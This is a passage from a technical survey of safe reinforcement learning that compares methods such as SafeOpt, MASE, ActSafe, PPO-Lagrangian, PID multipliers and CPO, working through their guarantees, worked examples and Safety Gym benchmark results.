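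Other papers have tried to estimate the norm. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from data during the run, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates it and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. Data alone can't bound a norm, so any such proof must also assume something about which functions are likely. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that SafeOpt-type algorithms can't currently be made safe in practice while they rely on a numerical norm bound.

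The slope repair does not extend easily to a deep RL agent. A policy acts over many steps, and a small change in an early action can grow at each later one. If differences between two trajectories grow by up to 10% per step, the slope limit for a 100-step episode contains a factor of about 14,000, and the certified steps become too small to be useful. SafeOpt and LoSBO also search a grid of choices, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. A variant of LoSBO avoids the grid and handles somewhat more dimensions, but a policy network may have hundreds of thousands of weights.

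### MASE and the emergency stop

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, check single actions instead of searching over policies. In their scheme, MASE, any reinforcement learning algorithm may propose the policy, while a separate model predicts the cost of each action and how large the error in that prediction could be. The agent takes only actions that pass the usual pessimistic check. If none pass, it makes an emergency stop, which ends the episode and returns it to the start.

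The safety proof is the same short proof as for linear MDPs, and the stop is safe by assumption. The stop also carries a penalty, which the agent assigns to the action that led it into the dead end. The penalty is inversely proportional to the width, so a dead end identified with little uncertainty gets a larger penalty than one that may only reflect a lack of data.

MASE comes in several forms, with different guarantees:

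| Form of MASE | Cost model | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear | known features, known link function | proved at every step | proved after a waiting period |
| Exact Gaussian process | fixed kernel, known norm limit | proved at every step | no theorem |
| Safety Gym agent | deep Gaussian process | observed | observed |

A generalised linear model passes the linear prediction $\langle\phi(s,a),\theta\rangle$ through a fixed curve, such as the logistic curve, which is useful for probabilities. The theorem requires the cost and the backups of the algorithm's optimistic values to have this form, which is a weaker condition than a linear MDP. The widths are elliptical, as in the linear case. Regret is counted only from episode $t^*$, by which time the widths have shrunk to half the safety margin of the best policy. Over $T$ episodes, it is of order $H\sqrt{d^3(T-t^*)}$.

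That waiting period may never end. The formula for $t^*$ contains the smallest eigenvalue of the average feature matrix, which is zero if the data leave one direction of feature space unexplored. (The proof also uses an eigenvalue where it needs the square root, so $t^*$ should be larger than stated. The argument survives with the longer wait.)

The regret theorem does not carry over to the Gaussian process version, but the safety theorem does. Neither applies to the Safety Gym experiments. The agent there learns its policy with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, and predicts cost with a deep Gaussian process, in which the output of one process feeds the next. The researchers fit this model approximately, using 128 reference points in place of the full data, and they list no multiplier or norm limit among their settings. Even an exact Gaussian process would not have restored the guarantee, because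 the cost in these tasks jumps from 0 outside a hazard to 1 inside it, and a function with such a jump has no finite norm under their kernel, which generates only smooth functions.

The agent nevertheless kept every episode within its budget of 20 on both tasks, over five random seeds, while TRPO without a constraint and three constrained methods all had violations. It learned faster than the safest of the three but ended with a lower reward than the other methods. It also stopped often:

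| Task | Emergency stops in 500 episodes | In the last 100 |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 154 | 24 |
| CarGoal1 | 397 | 46 |

The Gaussian process may have contributed little to the clean record. MASE limits the cost of the next action to whatever remains of the budget, apart from discounting. Since no action costs more than 1, every action is allowed while at least 1 unit remains, whatever the model predicts. A counter that stopped the episode as soon as less than 1 unit remained would also never exceed the budget. The cost model matters only after that point, when its predictions determine whether the agent can continue. In a further comparison, an agent that stops just after a violation had similar curves for reward and average cost.

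The result therefore depends mainly on the agent's ability to stop. Stopping takes no effort in a simulator, but in a warehouse a person may have to walk over and reset the robot. On the harder task, this could happen in nearly half of all episodes, even at the end of training. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, call the assumption restrictive because it in effect lets the agent stop time in any state.

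### From Gaussian processes to ensembles

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) models the environment's dynamics instead of the cost of each action. A Gaussian process predicts the next state, with an uncertainty interval for each coordinate. A policy counts as safe if its expected cost is within the budget under every model that stays inside these intervals. The agent first spends a number of episodes on safe policies that lead it to where the model is most uncertain, which enlarges the set of policies it can certify as safe. It then optimizes for reward.

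The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode and the final policy is close to the best one reachable. It assumes normally distributed noise, an initial set of safe policies, and a known bound on the norm of the dynamics under the kernel. The need for a known bound is also a problem for SafeOpt, and here it applies to every coordinate of the state.

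On two small control problems, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, As and colleagues ran the Gaussian process version for ten episodes and saw no constraint violations, though it earned somewhat less reward. The same algorithm did violate the constraints when it planned with the mean prediction alone. This is good evidence for pessimistic planning, because little else differed between the two versions. Even on these small problems, the implementation searched for the worst case among a limited number of sampled trajectories, so it may miss the true worst case.

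For tasks with camera images, they replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble, a group of neural networks that learn the same dynamics separately. The more the networks disagree about the next state, the larger the uncertainty $\sigma(s,a)$. The agent then plans with an inflated cost,

$$c(s,a)+\lambda\,\lVert\sigma(s,a)\rVert .$$

A large enough $\lambda$ makes this a true upper bound on cost if the widths are valid. Wendl and colleagues give a sufficient value in their own theorem:

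$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $d_S$ is the number of state coordinates and $\bar C$ the larger of the maximum cost and the maximum of the kernel. With $\gamma=0.99$, 20 coordinates, $\beta=10$, noise of 0.1 and $\bar C=1$, this is about 54,000. At that price, a total uncertainty of 0.0005 over an episode would use up a budget of 25. As and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a setting to tune.

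They also let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps (200 episodes of 1,000 steps) before any safety requirement applies. They argue that nobody can keep an untrained network safe without prior knowledge. This period is only 4% of the training data, and exempting it is reasonable if the robot can practise in an empty hall, but the safety theorem covers every episode from the first.

After this warm-up, ActSafe had far fewer violations on Safety Gym than the comparison methods, and slightly less reward than the best of them. In another test, the agent practised for 300,000 steps in one simulator and then moved to a second one with different motor gearing and floor friction. It did not always make the move safely without the inflated cost and with an ordinary multiplier in place of a more cautious optimiser. The choice of optimiser also mattered by itself, because with a multiplier-based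 method the agent broke its constraints even when it started from the same warm-up data.

### How many models are enough

Checking a policy against every plausible model is intractable, and an ensemble checks only a few. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the usual approximations lose the original guarantees, and they prove safety for a method that checks only sampled models. Their algorithm draws $M$ possible environments from a Gaussian process and requires the policy to stay within a slightly reduced cost budget in all of them. If at least one of the $M$ environments is everywhere within $\zeta$ of the real one, the policy's real cost is within the full budget.

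The number of draws that makes this likely is

$$M\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-d_S(B^2/2+\varphi(\zeta))}\big)},$$

where $\varphi(\zeta)$ grows as the required accuracy becomes finer. For four state coordinates, a norm limit of 3 and $\delta=0.01$, this is more than 300 million draws even with $\varphi$ set to zero. With 20 coordinates it is above $10^{39}$. Vignola and colleagues say plainly that the bound is a worst case and that far fewer draws gave safe policies in practice. They also scale the method to neural ensembles and run it on a physical robot, where the theorem no longer applies.

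The gap between the two numbers leaves open how far to trust ensembles. The bound may be too cautious for real robots, because it covers every function the kernel allows, including unrealistic ones. However, the draws in the theorem come from a known distribution that spreads out wherever data are missing, whereas the predictions of networks trained on the same data need not spread out there. The networks may all make the same extrapolation error and so disagree too little where data are missing.

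Wendl and colleagues rely less on the learned policy being safe. Their agent, SOOPER, has a cautious fallback policy, trained on earlier data or in a simulator. At every step it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the fallback's future cost. If the budget is 25, the cost so far is 15 and the prediction is 8, the total is 23 and the agent may continue with its own action. If the next action would raise the prediction to 11, the total would be 26, so the agent switches to the fallback. This removes the need for an emergency stop, but the prediction still comes from a learned model, and the proof still assumes a known norm limit and valid widths.

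### Are the widths calibrated?

A width is calibrated if it contains the truth as often as it should. Fiedler and colleagues tested this for Gaussian processes with the multiplier guessed as 2, using 100 functions and 10,000 data sets for each. In 27% of cases the true function left the band at some point, and the rate varied greatly between functions. The model used exactly the right kernel, which made the test easier, but the measurements covered only a quarter of the range on which the researchers checked the band, which made it harder. Far from the data, the band extends only 2 units either way, while a function with a norm of 10 can reach a value of 10.

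The safety results for ensembles don't establish whether the widths are accurate. They measure the cost and reward of the whole system, which can behave well with inaccurate widths if it rarely goes near the limit or if a tuned $\lambda$ happens to compensate.

For neural models, As et al. and Wendl et al. suggest recalibration, which rescales the predicted widths after training until the right share of outcomes falls inside them. This is worth doing, but it makes the widths right only on average, and the theorems require them to contain the truth at every state and action at once. If each step of a 100-step episode independently has a 1% chance of falling outside the widths, 63% of episodes contain at least one miss.

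The agent's choices make underestimated costs more common than they are in the held-out data. Those data reflect the policy that collected them, whereas the agent picks actions with low predicted cost, which include a disproportionate share of the actions whose cost the model underestimates. If 100 high-reward actions are unsafe and each has an independent 1% chance of passing the check, the chance that at least one passes is again 63%, and an agent that maximises reward will find any that does.

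### Exploration without safety

Designers can adopt the exploration bonus with less concern, because errors in it usually reduce only the reward. As and colleagues found the bonus valuable in tasks where rewards are rare. On a sparse-reward version of the cart-pole problem, the two agents that used model uncertainty to explore learned something useful, but those that acted greedily or at random did not.

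Ishfaq, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Provable and Practical*, applied an exploration method for linear MDPs to Atari games. Their agent adds random noise to each gradient step, a technique called Langevin Monte Carlo. In linear regression, weights trained this way keep fluctuating around the best fit, and their predictions spread out in proportion to the elliptical width. The agent therefore tries uncertain actions more often without computing a data matrix. Ishfaq and colleagues proved a regret bound of order $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ in a linear MDP, the same order as the bound of Jin and colleagues, and then applied the noisy updates to a deep Q-network. On several Atari games that are hard to explore, the resulting agent matched or beat leading deep RL methods. The method suits exploration better than safety, because a random draw falls below the estimate half the time, so it cannot serve as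 an upper limit on cost.

Exploration bonuses have done less well on the same games. With one feature per state-action pair, the elliptical width after $N$ visits is $1/\sqrt{N+1}$. Exact screens seldom repeat in Atari games, so the popular bonuses imitate this width with estimates of how novel a screen is. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2020), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested several of these bonuses on the same learner, an improved DQN called Rainbow. The bonuses raised scores on Montezuma's Revenge, which had become the standard test for them. On the other hard games they did not meaningfully improve on occasional random actions, and on easy games they often did worse. Extending training from 200 million to a billion frames did not help on the hard games. Taïga and colleagues suspect that much of the reported progress on Montezuma's Revenge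 came from changes to the networks rather than from better exploration.

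## The constraint multiplier and measured violations

Most deep RL agents with a cost budget rely on a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable penalty weight on cost, and compute no confidence width. Many algorithms with proofs, including OPDOP, also use a multiplier, so practice and theory are most alike here. Both have the problem that costs tend to oscillate above and below the budget.

### The primal-dual loop

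The method replaces the constrained problem with a single quantity, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^\pi-\lambda\,(V_c^\pi-b).$$

The policy changes so as to raise it, and the multiplier $\lambda$ changes so as to lower it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint. In the standard form that Müller and colleagues analyse, rewritten here for costs, the updates after episode $k$ are

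$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\propto \pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta\,(Q_r(s,a)-\lambda_k Q_c(s,a))},\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k+\eta\,(C_k-b),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and the algorithm keeps $\lambda$ between 0 and a cap. Actions whose value is high after deducting the price of their cost become more likely. Researchers call the policy the primal variable and the multiplier the dual variable, hence "primal-dual".

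The multiplier has to move in small steps because the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$. Fully minimising it over $\lambda$ would set $\lambda$ to 0 whenever the cost is under budget and to its cap whenever the cost is over budget. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this a bang-bang response and notes that rewarding the policy for randomness does not prevent it.

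Small steps don't prevent oscillation either. Suppose that near a budget of 25, each extra unit of cost earns the warehouse robot one extra unit of reward. Spending more then pays as long as $\lambda$ is below 1. After each episode, the robot's expected cost changes by $10\times(1-\lambda)$, and the multiplier changes by 0.1 times the excess. Starting from $\lambda=0$ and a cost of 30, the run goes like this:

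| Episode | Expected cost | Excess over 25 | Multiplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | +5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 35 | +10 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 30 | +5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 20 | −5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 15 | −10 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 20 | −5 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 30 | +5 | 0.5 |

The cycle repeats from episode 7 onward. The average cost is exactly 25, so the average reward equals that of a policy whose cost is always 25. The regret and the offsetting violation are both zero over each cycle, but half the episodes are over budget, and the excess-only violation is 20,000 after 6,000 episodes.

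The swings occur because the multiplier lags behind the cost. After episode 3, the cost is already falling, but the multiplier is at its highest because it has added up three episodes of excess cost. It then takes three episodes below the cost limit to bring the multiplier back down, and by then the robot is too cautious and the multiplier is too low.

This running total also explains why the theorems often bound the offsetting violation. If the multiplier starts at zero and never reaches its cap, the summed excess is at most the current multiplier divided by the step size. In the example, the multiplier peaks at 2 and the step size is 0.1, so the sum cannot exceed 20. The same argument does not bound the excess-only violation, because episodes under the limit lower the multiplier without reducing that violation.

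### The average policy and the last one

Müller and colleagues explain that, in the basic loop, the mixture of all the policies from training converges to a solution, while the latest policy may circle around that solution indefinitely. In the example, the mixture picks each of the six policies with equal probability, so its expected cost is 25 and it satisfies the constraint. In any single episode, the robot still has an even chance of running a policy that is over budget.

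Engineers rarely deploy the mixture, because it would require storing every network from training. Averaging their weights into one network doesn't solve this, because that network generally doesn't behave like the average of their policies. Engineers usually keep the last network, which the theorem doesn't cover. If training stops after episode 2, they deploy a policy with a cost of 35, and after episode 5, one with a cost of 15. They can test several saved networks and keep a safe one, but the evidence for its safety then comes from the test rather than the theorem.

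### Last-iterate guarantees

Müller and colleagues were the first to prove a guarantee for a primal-dual algorithm in an unknown environment without letting episodes that satisfy the constraint offset episodes that violate it. They add two terms to the Lagrangian. One rewards randomness in the policy's choices, and the other pulls the multiplier towards zero.

In the example, suppose the second term makes the multiplier lose 10% of its value before each update. The swings now shrink by about 5% per episode, but the run settles at a cost of 26. The multiplier has to stay at 1 to keep the robot's cost from rising further, and replacing the 0.1 it loses each time takes a constant excess of 1. If the multiplier loses only 1%, the cost settles at 25.1, but the swings shrink by only 0.5% per episode. The algorithm therefore has to weaken the second term as the number of episodes grows, but slowly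 enough for the swings to die out.

This compromise makes the guarantee weak. Over $K$ episodes, the regret and the violation, each counted without offsetting, are at most of order $K^{0.93}$. Halving the bound on the average excess takes about 16,000 times as many episodes. Even when the algorithm knows the exact value of every policy, the number of updates needed to bring the last policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best grows as $\varepsilon^{-10}$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about a thousand times as many updates.

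Müller and colleagues tested the method in random environments with five states, five actions and five steps, over five runs, and counted violations throughout learning. They made reward and safety conflict, because otherwise the constraint is easy to satisfy and nothing oscillates. With the two added terms, the oscillations died down. A larger learning rate made the unmodified algorithm oscillate faster but did not change the size of the oscillations. The unmodified algorithm did better on the offsetting measure, so the ranking depended on the measure used. With the settings from the theorem, the benefit would have taken many episodes to appear, so they chose the settings by experiment.

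*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) removes the remaining excess with a safety margin. In the robot example, if the designer sets the budget to 24 instead of the true 25, a multiplier that loses 10% per episode makes the cost settle at exactly 25. The paper's algorithm, FlexDOME, reduces both the margin and the pull that shrinks the multiplier in proportion to $t^{-1/6}$, where $t$ is the episode number. The total excess then stays constant up to logarithmic factors as training continues, and with suitable settings the last policy eventually has no violation.

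The tradeoff is regret of order $T^{5/6}$ over $T$ episodes. Under this bound, halving the average regret takes 64 times as many episodes, compared with four times under a $\sqrt T$ bound. The constant in the violation bound can also be very large. The proof allows the maximum violation in every episode until the margin becomes small, which takes on the order of $(H^3C_B)^3$ episodes, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode and $C_B$ depends on the size of the problem. With $H = 5$, that is about two million episodes even if $C_B$ is only 1.

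Zuo and colleagues ran FlexDOME in random environments with 20 states, five actions and five steps, over five seeds, again counting violations during learning. FlexDOME had almost no violations, while the two algorithms they compared it with kept accumulating them. With a fixed limit, it had slightly more regret than the better of the two. When they removed the regularisation, the oscillations returned. However, they multiplied the margin by 0.00001 because the theorem's margin was too cautious to be useful. The experiment supports combining a damped multiplier with a small margin, but it doesn't test the margin the theorem requires.

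Both theorems are tabular. The algorithms count visits to each state and action separately, and the bounds grow with the number of states, so neither result applies to neural networks.

### PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian puts the same multiplier into PPO. The agent estimates one advantage for reward and another for cost, and PPO's clipped objective uses the combination

$$\hat A=\hat A_r-\lambda\hat A_c .$$

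Many implementations divide this by $1+\lambda$ so that a large multiplier does not cause huge policy updates. Then reward and cost count equally at $\lambda=1$, and cost has nine tenths of the weight at $\lambda=9$.

OPDOP's proof covers neither plain PPO nor PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian also updates its multiplier from noisy cost measurements, so the multiplier responds to noise as well as to real violations. If an agent collects 20 episodes before each update and the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 30, the average cost has a standard error of about 6.7, more than a quarter of a budget of 25.

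### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the oscillation as a problem in control engineering. A multiplier that adds up past excess is an integral controller, and engineers have long known that such controllers overshoot. The usual remedy adds a term proportional to the current excess and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing:

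$$\lambda_k=\Big[K_I\sum_{i\le k}e_i+K_P\,e_k+K_D\,(C_k-C_{k-1})\Big]_+,\qquad e_k=C_k-b .$$

In the warehouse run, $K_I$ was 0.1 and the other two gains were zero. Raising $K_P$ to 0.05 changes the costs to 30, 32.5, 26.3, 21.9, 22.8 and 25.5, and the swings shrink by about 30% per episode. The proportional term is zero when the cost equals the budget, so unlike the pull towards zero, it does not leave the cost permanently above budget. But with $K_P=0.2$, the robot overreacts to each error, and its cost ends up alternating between 20 and 30 forever.

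Adding a quadratic penalty on the excess to the Lagrangian produces the proportional term, and the result is called the augmented Lagrangian. In tabular problems, an augmented-Lagrangian algorithm that starts with a known safe policy has an excess-only bound of order $\sqrt T$, according to Zuo and colleagues. That algorithm solves a much harder optimisation problem in each episode than PID does, so its bound does not transfer to PID, but it suggests that the damping has some theoretical basis.

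Stooke and colleagues reported the best results so far on Safety Gym and less sensitivity to settings. Later tests have been less favourable. *CSPO* (2026) points out that the method's damping adds more settings to tune, and two other papers show how much the tuning can matter. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), changing the derivative gain $K_D$ from 1 to 0.001 on the CarPush task raised the violation rate from 51% to 99.8% and the average cost from 35 to 121. On CarButton, the violation rate was at least 99.8% at every gain tested. These are single figures with no spread across seeds. *LOCU* (2026) tried several sets of gains on a task with more than one constraint and found that only a narrow range kept the costs reasonably steady.

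*Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference in costs during training between PID and an ordinary multiplier on TRPO in Safety Gym's Car Goal task, even after considerable tuning. Its own method, Sauté, adds the remaining budget to the state the agent sees.

| Method | Mean cost | Cost exceeded in 10% of episodes | Cost exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without a constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
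| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

All five methods, including the one with no constraint, would meet a cost budget of 25 on average. In four of them, about one episode in ten has a cost of roughly twice that or more. PID has the lowest mean cost of the four, but its worst episodes have the highest costs. The multiplier responds only to the mean, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid a few very high-cost episodes as long as the others have low costs.

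All of these papers used PID as a baseline for their own methods, which gives researchers less reason to find its best settings. But an engineer with a new robot also has to find good settings, and each bad one tried may cause real constraint violations.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), published in 2017, tries to make every update safe instead of waiting for a penalty to build up. It starts from an exact identity for the change in discounted cost between the current policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$:

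$$J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi',\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

Here $A_c^\pi$, the cost advantage, measures how much more an action costs than the current policy's average. The agent cannot compute the right-hand side, because it has not yet seen which states the new policy will visit. CPO uses the states that the current policy visited and keeps the new policy close to the current one. It measures closeness by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which it limits to $\delta$. If the approximated cost stays within the budget $b$, the true cost satisfies

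$$J_c(\pi')\;\le\;b+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state.

Unlike the bounds for the primal-dual loop, this one applies to each policy separately, so low-cost episodes cannot offset high-cost ones. But with $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the second term is 140. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound is vacuous. Since $\delta$ appears under a square root, reducing the term to 1.4 would require policy updates with a divergence 10,000 times smaller.

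CPO's implementation also departs from its derivation by using a linear approximation of the cost and a quadratic approximation of the divergence, both estimated from samples. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2023) says that these approximations can lead to inappropriate updates. If no nearby policy appears to meet the budget, CPO switches to a recovery step that ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as possible.

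*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows with a two-state example that recovery can leave the agent safe but unproductive. In warehouse terms, the robot can reach the dock only through a corridor, where it may hit someone if it drives fast but is safe if it drives slowly. The best policy is to enter the corridor and drive slowly. With a budget of zero, a robot that starts with random actions is over budget, so CPO changes the policy in whatever way cuts cost fastest. As long as the robot sometimes drives fast in the corridor, entering more often would raise the cost, so CPO never makes the robot enter more often, even with exact calculations. If the robot enters half the time at first, it never earns more than half the best reward.

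### Costs on the benchmarks

Most evidence about these agents comes from Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. In a typical task, a simulated robot drives to a series of goals and incurs a cost of 1 for each step spent in a hazard. The usual limit is 25 per episode, which allows the robot to spend 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode in hazards. Ji and colleagues rebuilt Safety Gym as Safety-Gymnasium, using software that was still maintained, and compared 16 algorithms in 54 environments.

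CPO performed worse in the original Safety Gym experiments than its stronger theory suggested. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that CPO sacrificed safety to keep rewards high, while the multiplier methods gave up reward on the hardest robot, which had four legs.

Zhao and colleagues then ran a more controlled comparison. They built every method on TRPO, with the same network size and a target cost of zero, and tuned each method's own settings. They measured the cost per episode and the cost rate, which averages over all of training. In four representative tasks, multiplier and penalty methods had the lowest costs, followed by CPO and its variant PCPO, and then by methods that correct each action with a separate safety layer. Safety layers do better in the overview of all tasks, so the ranking depends on the task. CPO learned safe behaviour with simple robots but struggled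 with many-jointed ones. These comparisons average normalised scores without reporting the spread.

None of the CPO or multiplier methods in GUARD reliably reached zero cost. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, showed the same failure in a sample training run on Safety Gym. They attribute the failure to the cost signal, which is 0 until the robot enters a hazard. As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer examples of danger for training the cost estimate.

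*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) compares its method, IP3O, with CPO, PCPO, PPO-Lagrangian, PID and others at the usual budget of 25. IP3O uses a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier. Below the budget, this penalty becomes a small bonus for extra caution. If $x$ is the cost minus the budget, the penalty is $\eta x$ above the budget and $\eta\alpha(e^{x/\alpha}-1)$ below it. IP3O had the fewest violations on two of three benchmark suites. On the Goal and Button tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, it earned more reward but frequently broke the constraint. The paper reports these results as plots against the limit.

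The paper includes a theorem that the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one if $\eta$ is at least the ideal multiplier $\lambda^*$, but the proof relies on an inequality that fails just below the budget whenever $\eta$ is larger than $\lambda^*$. If reward is linear in cost, as in the warehouse run, the best policy under the penalty has a cost $\alpha\ln(\eta/\lambda^*)$ below the budget. With $\eta$ twice $\lambda^*$, that is 0.69 below for $\alpha=1$ and 0.07 below for $\alpha=0.1$. The penalty therefore creates a safety margin that shrinks with $\alpha$. This fits the paper's tests on two simulated running robots, where lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the reward and led to frequent violations.

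Wagner and colleagues set the budget to zero and compared their method, SB-TRPO, with ten others on the hardest level of Safety-Gymnasium's driving tasks and on two speed-limit tasks. They trained each agent for 20 million steps with five seeds and measured cost over the last 50 episodes. They assume training takes place where violations do no harm, so they don't compare the methods' total violation during training.

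| Method | Cost, Car Circle | Cost, Point Goal | Episodes without any cost, Point Goal | Reward, Point Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 22 | 42 | 47% | 2.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18 | 17 | 79% | 0.1 |
| PID | 27 | 17 | 81% | −2.3 |
| CPO | 1.0 | 9.3 | 86% | −1.5 |
| SB-TRPO | 0.3 | 18 | 68% | 2.4 |

These averages are uncertain. For example, the cost of PPO-Lagrangian on Car Circle was 22 with a standard deviation of 37.

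A multiplier works especially poorly with a budget of zero. Cost can't be negative, so it can never drop below the budget, and the multiplier can increase but never decrease. If the multiplier starts too low, the agent is unsafe for a long time, and if it grows too high, the agent becomes permanently overcautious. Raising the budget to 15 did not help much. On the easier tasks, the agents used the extra allowance and became less safe without earning much more reward.

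### Whether stronger theorems mean fewer violations

Wagner and colleagues found that CPO had lower costs than PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PID on all seven of their tasks, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that the multiplier methods had lower costs than CPO. Both studies set the target cost to zero. Tuning is one likely reason for the difference, since Zhao and colleagues adjusted the multiplier's learning rate for best performance, while Wagner and colleagues used a software library's default settings.

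CPO's low costs in the second study are also weak evidence for its theorem, because CPO's reward was negative on five of the seven tasks. Wagner and colleagues compared the direction of its updates on Car Circle with the direction that would increase reward. The angle between the two was mostly 90 degrees or more, which indicates that CPO spent much of its training in recovery, which is what it does when it can't find an update that keeps the approximated cost within the budget. The bound above assumes that CPO has found such an update. The low costs therefore probably come from a simple rule, cutting cost and ignoring reward, that needs no theorem about small steps.

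PCPO further weakens the case for a link between theoretical bounds and measured violations. Like CPO, it has an upper bound on constraint violation, but its final cost on the Swimmer speed-limit task was 73, compared with 0.02 for CPO and 6.5 for PPO-Lagrangian, which has no such bound.

SB-TRPO has the most ambitious theorem of the methods in the table. Each update must achieve a fixed fraction, here 75%, of the largest cost reduction available near the current policy, and can use the remaining freedom to raise reward. In a finite environment with exact updates, the cost converges to the lowest achievable level and the reward to the best possible at that cost. The robot can keep entering the corridor while it learns to drive slowly. The neural version had a positive reward on all seven tasks, which suggests that the idea behind the theorem is useful. But it had a higher cost than CPO on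 six of them, and about a third of its episodes on the two Goal tasks included a violation.

For deep agents, a stronger theorem has not reliably meant fewer violations. The tabular experiments are more encouraging, because the algorithms with guarantees for the last policy exceeded the budget less, although with settings far from those in the theorems. These experiments also measured the excess in each episode during learning, which is the quantity the theorems bound. Wagner and colleagues' final costs cannot test such a bound, and neither can an average cost, because episodes under the budget can offset episodes over it. Yu, Song and colleagues report in November 2026 that their method met its mean-cost budget in all six settings, but the robot whose cost swings between 15 and 35 would also meet a mean-cost budget of 25.

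## Whether the bounds predict how agents perform

Algorithms with stronger guarantees have not reliably had fewer violations, but the bounds might still predict which tasks are hard for a neural agent, even though the theorems don't cover that agent. A bound is a formula in the number of features, the episode length and sometimes the safety slack, so its value varies from task to task. For algorithms from linear MDP theory, these values are very large.

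### When a bound becomes informative

Ding and colleagues bound the regret and the offsetting violation of OPDOP by $dH^{2.5}\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no agent can lose more than $T$ in total. The regret bound is therefore vacuous until

$$dH^{2.5}\sqrt T<T,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad T>d^2H^5 .$$

Excess cost can't exceed 1 per step either, so the violation bound takes at least as long to become informative.

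For OPSE-LCMDP, the regret bound of Kitamura and colleagues over $K$ episodes has three terms:

$$H^2\sqrt{d^3K}\;+\;\frac{d^3H^4}{\xi^2}\;+\;\frac{H^4\sqrt{d^5K}}{\xi}.$$

The largest possible loss is now $HK$, and the last term alone exceeds it until $K$ reaches $d^5H^6/\xi^2$.

| Algorithm | Features | Steps per episode | Episodes until the regret bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPDOP | 10 | 10 | $10^6$ |
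| OPDOP | 512 | 1,000 | $2.6\times10^{17}$ |
| OPSE-LCMDP, slack 1 | 10 | 10 | $10^{11}$ |
| OPSE-LCMDP, slack 1 | 512 | 1,000 | $3.5\times10^{31}$ |

The OPDOP figures are $10^7$ and $2.6\times10^{20}$ steps. A layer of 512 units and an episode of 1,000 steps are ordinary for a simulated robot. A simulator running a million steps per second would need about eight million years to reach the larger figure.

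The constraint is a large part of why these bounds need so many episodes to become informative. Ding and colleagues note that comparable bounds without a constraint have one fewer factor of $H$, which reduces the number of episodes needed by a factor of $H^2$, or a million for 1,000-step episodes. With ten features and ten steps, the OPSE-LCMDP bound would be informative after 100,000 episodes instead of $10^{11}$ if it had only its first term.

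Setting the logarithm to one understates the threshold. OPDOP's bound contains the factor $\log(dT/p)$, where $p$ is the permitted chance of failure. With $d=H=10$ and $p=0.01$, including the logarithm raises the threshold from $10^7$ steps to about $9\times10^9$. The theorem also contains a constant that Ding and colleagues don't specify, so evaluating the bound exactly requires tracing that constant through the proof.

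The threshold also depends on the estimation method. In Ding and colleagues' model, an environment with five states and three actions needs 75 features. If each episode has four steps, OPDOP's general bound becomes informative after 5.8 million steps in this environment. Ding and colleagues also analyse a version for small tables that counts visits instead of fitting a regression, and its bound becomes informative after 77,000 steps.

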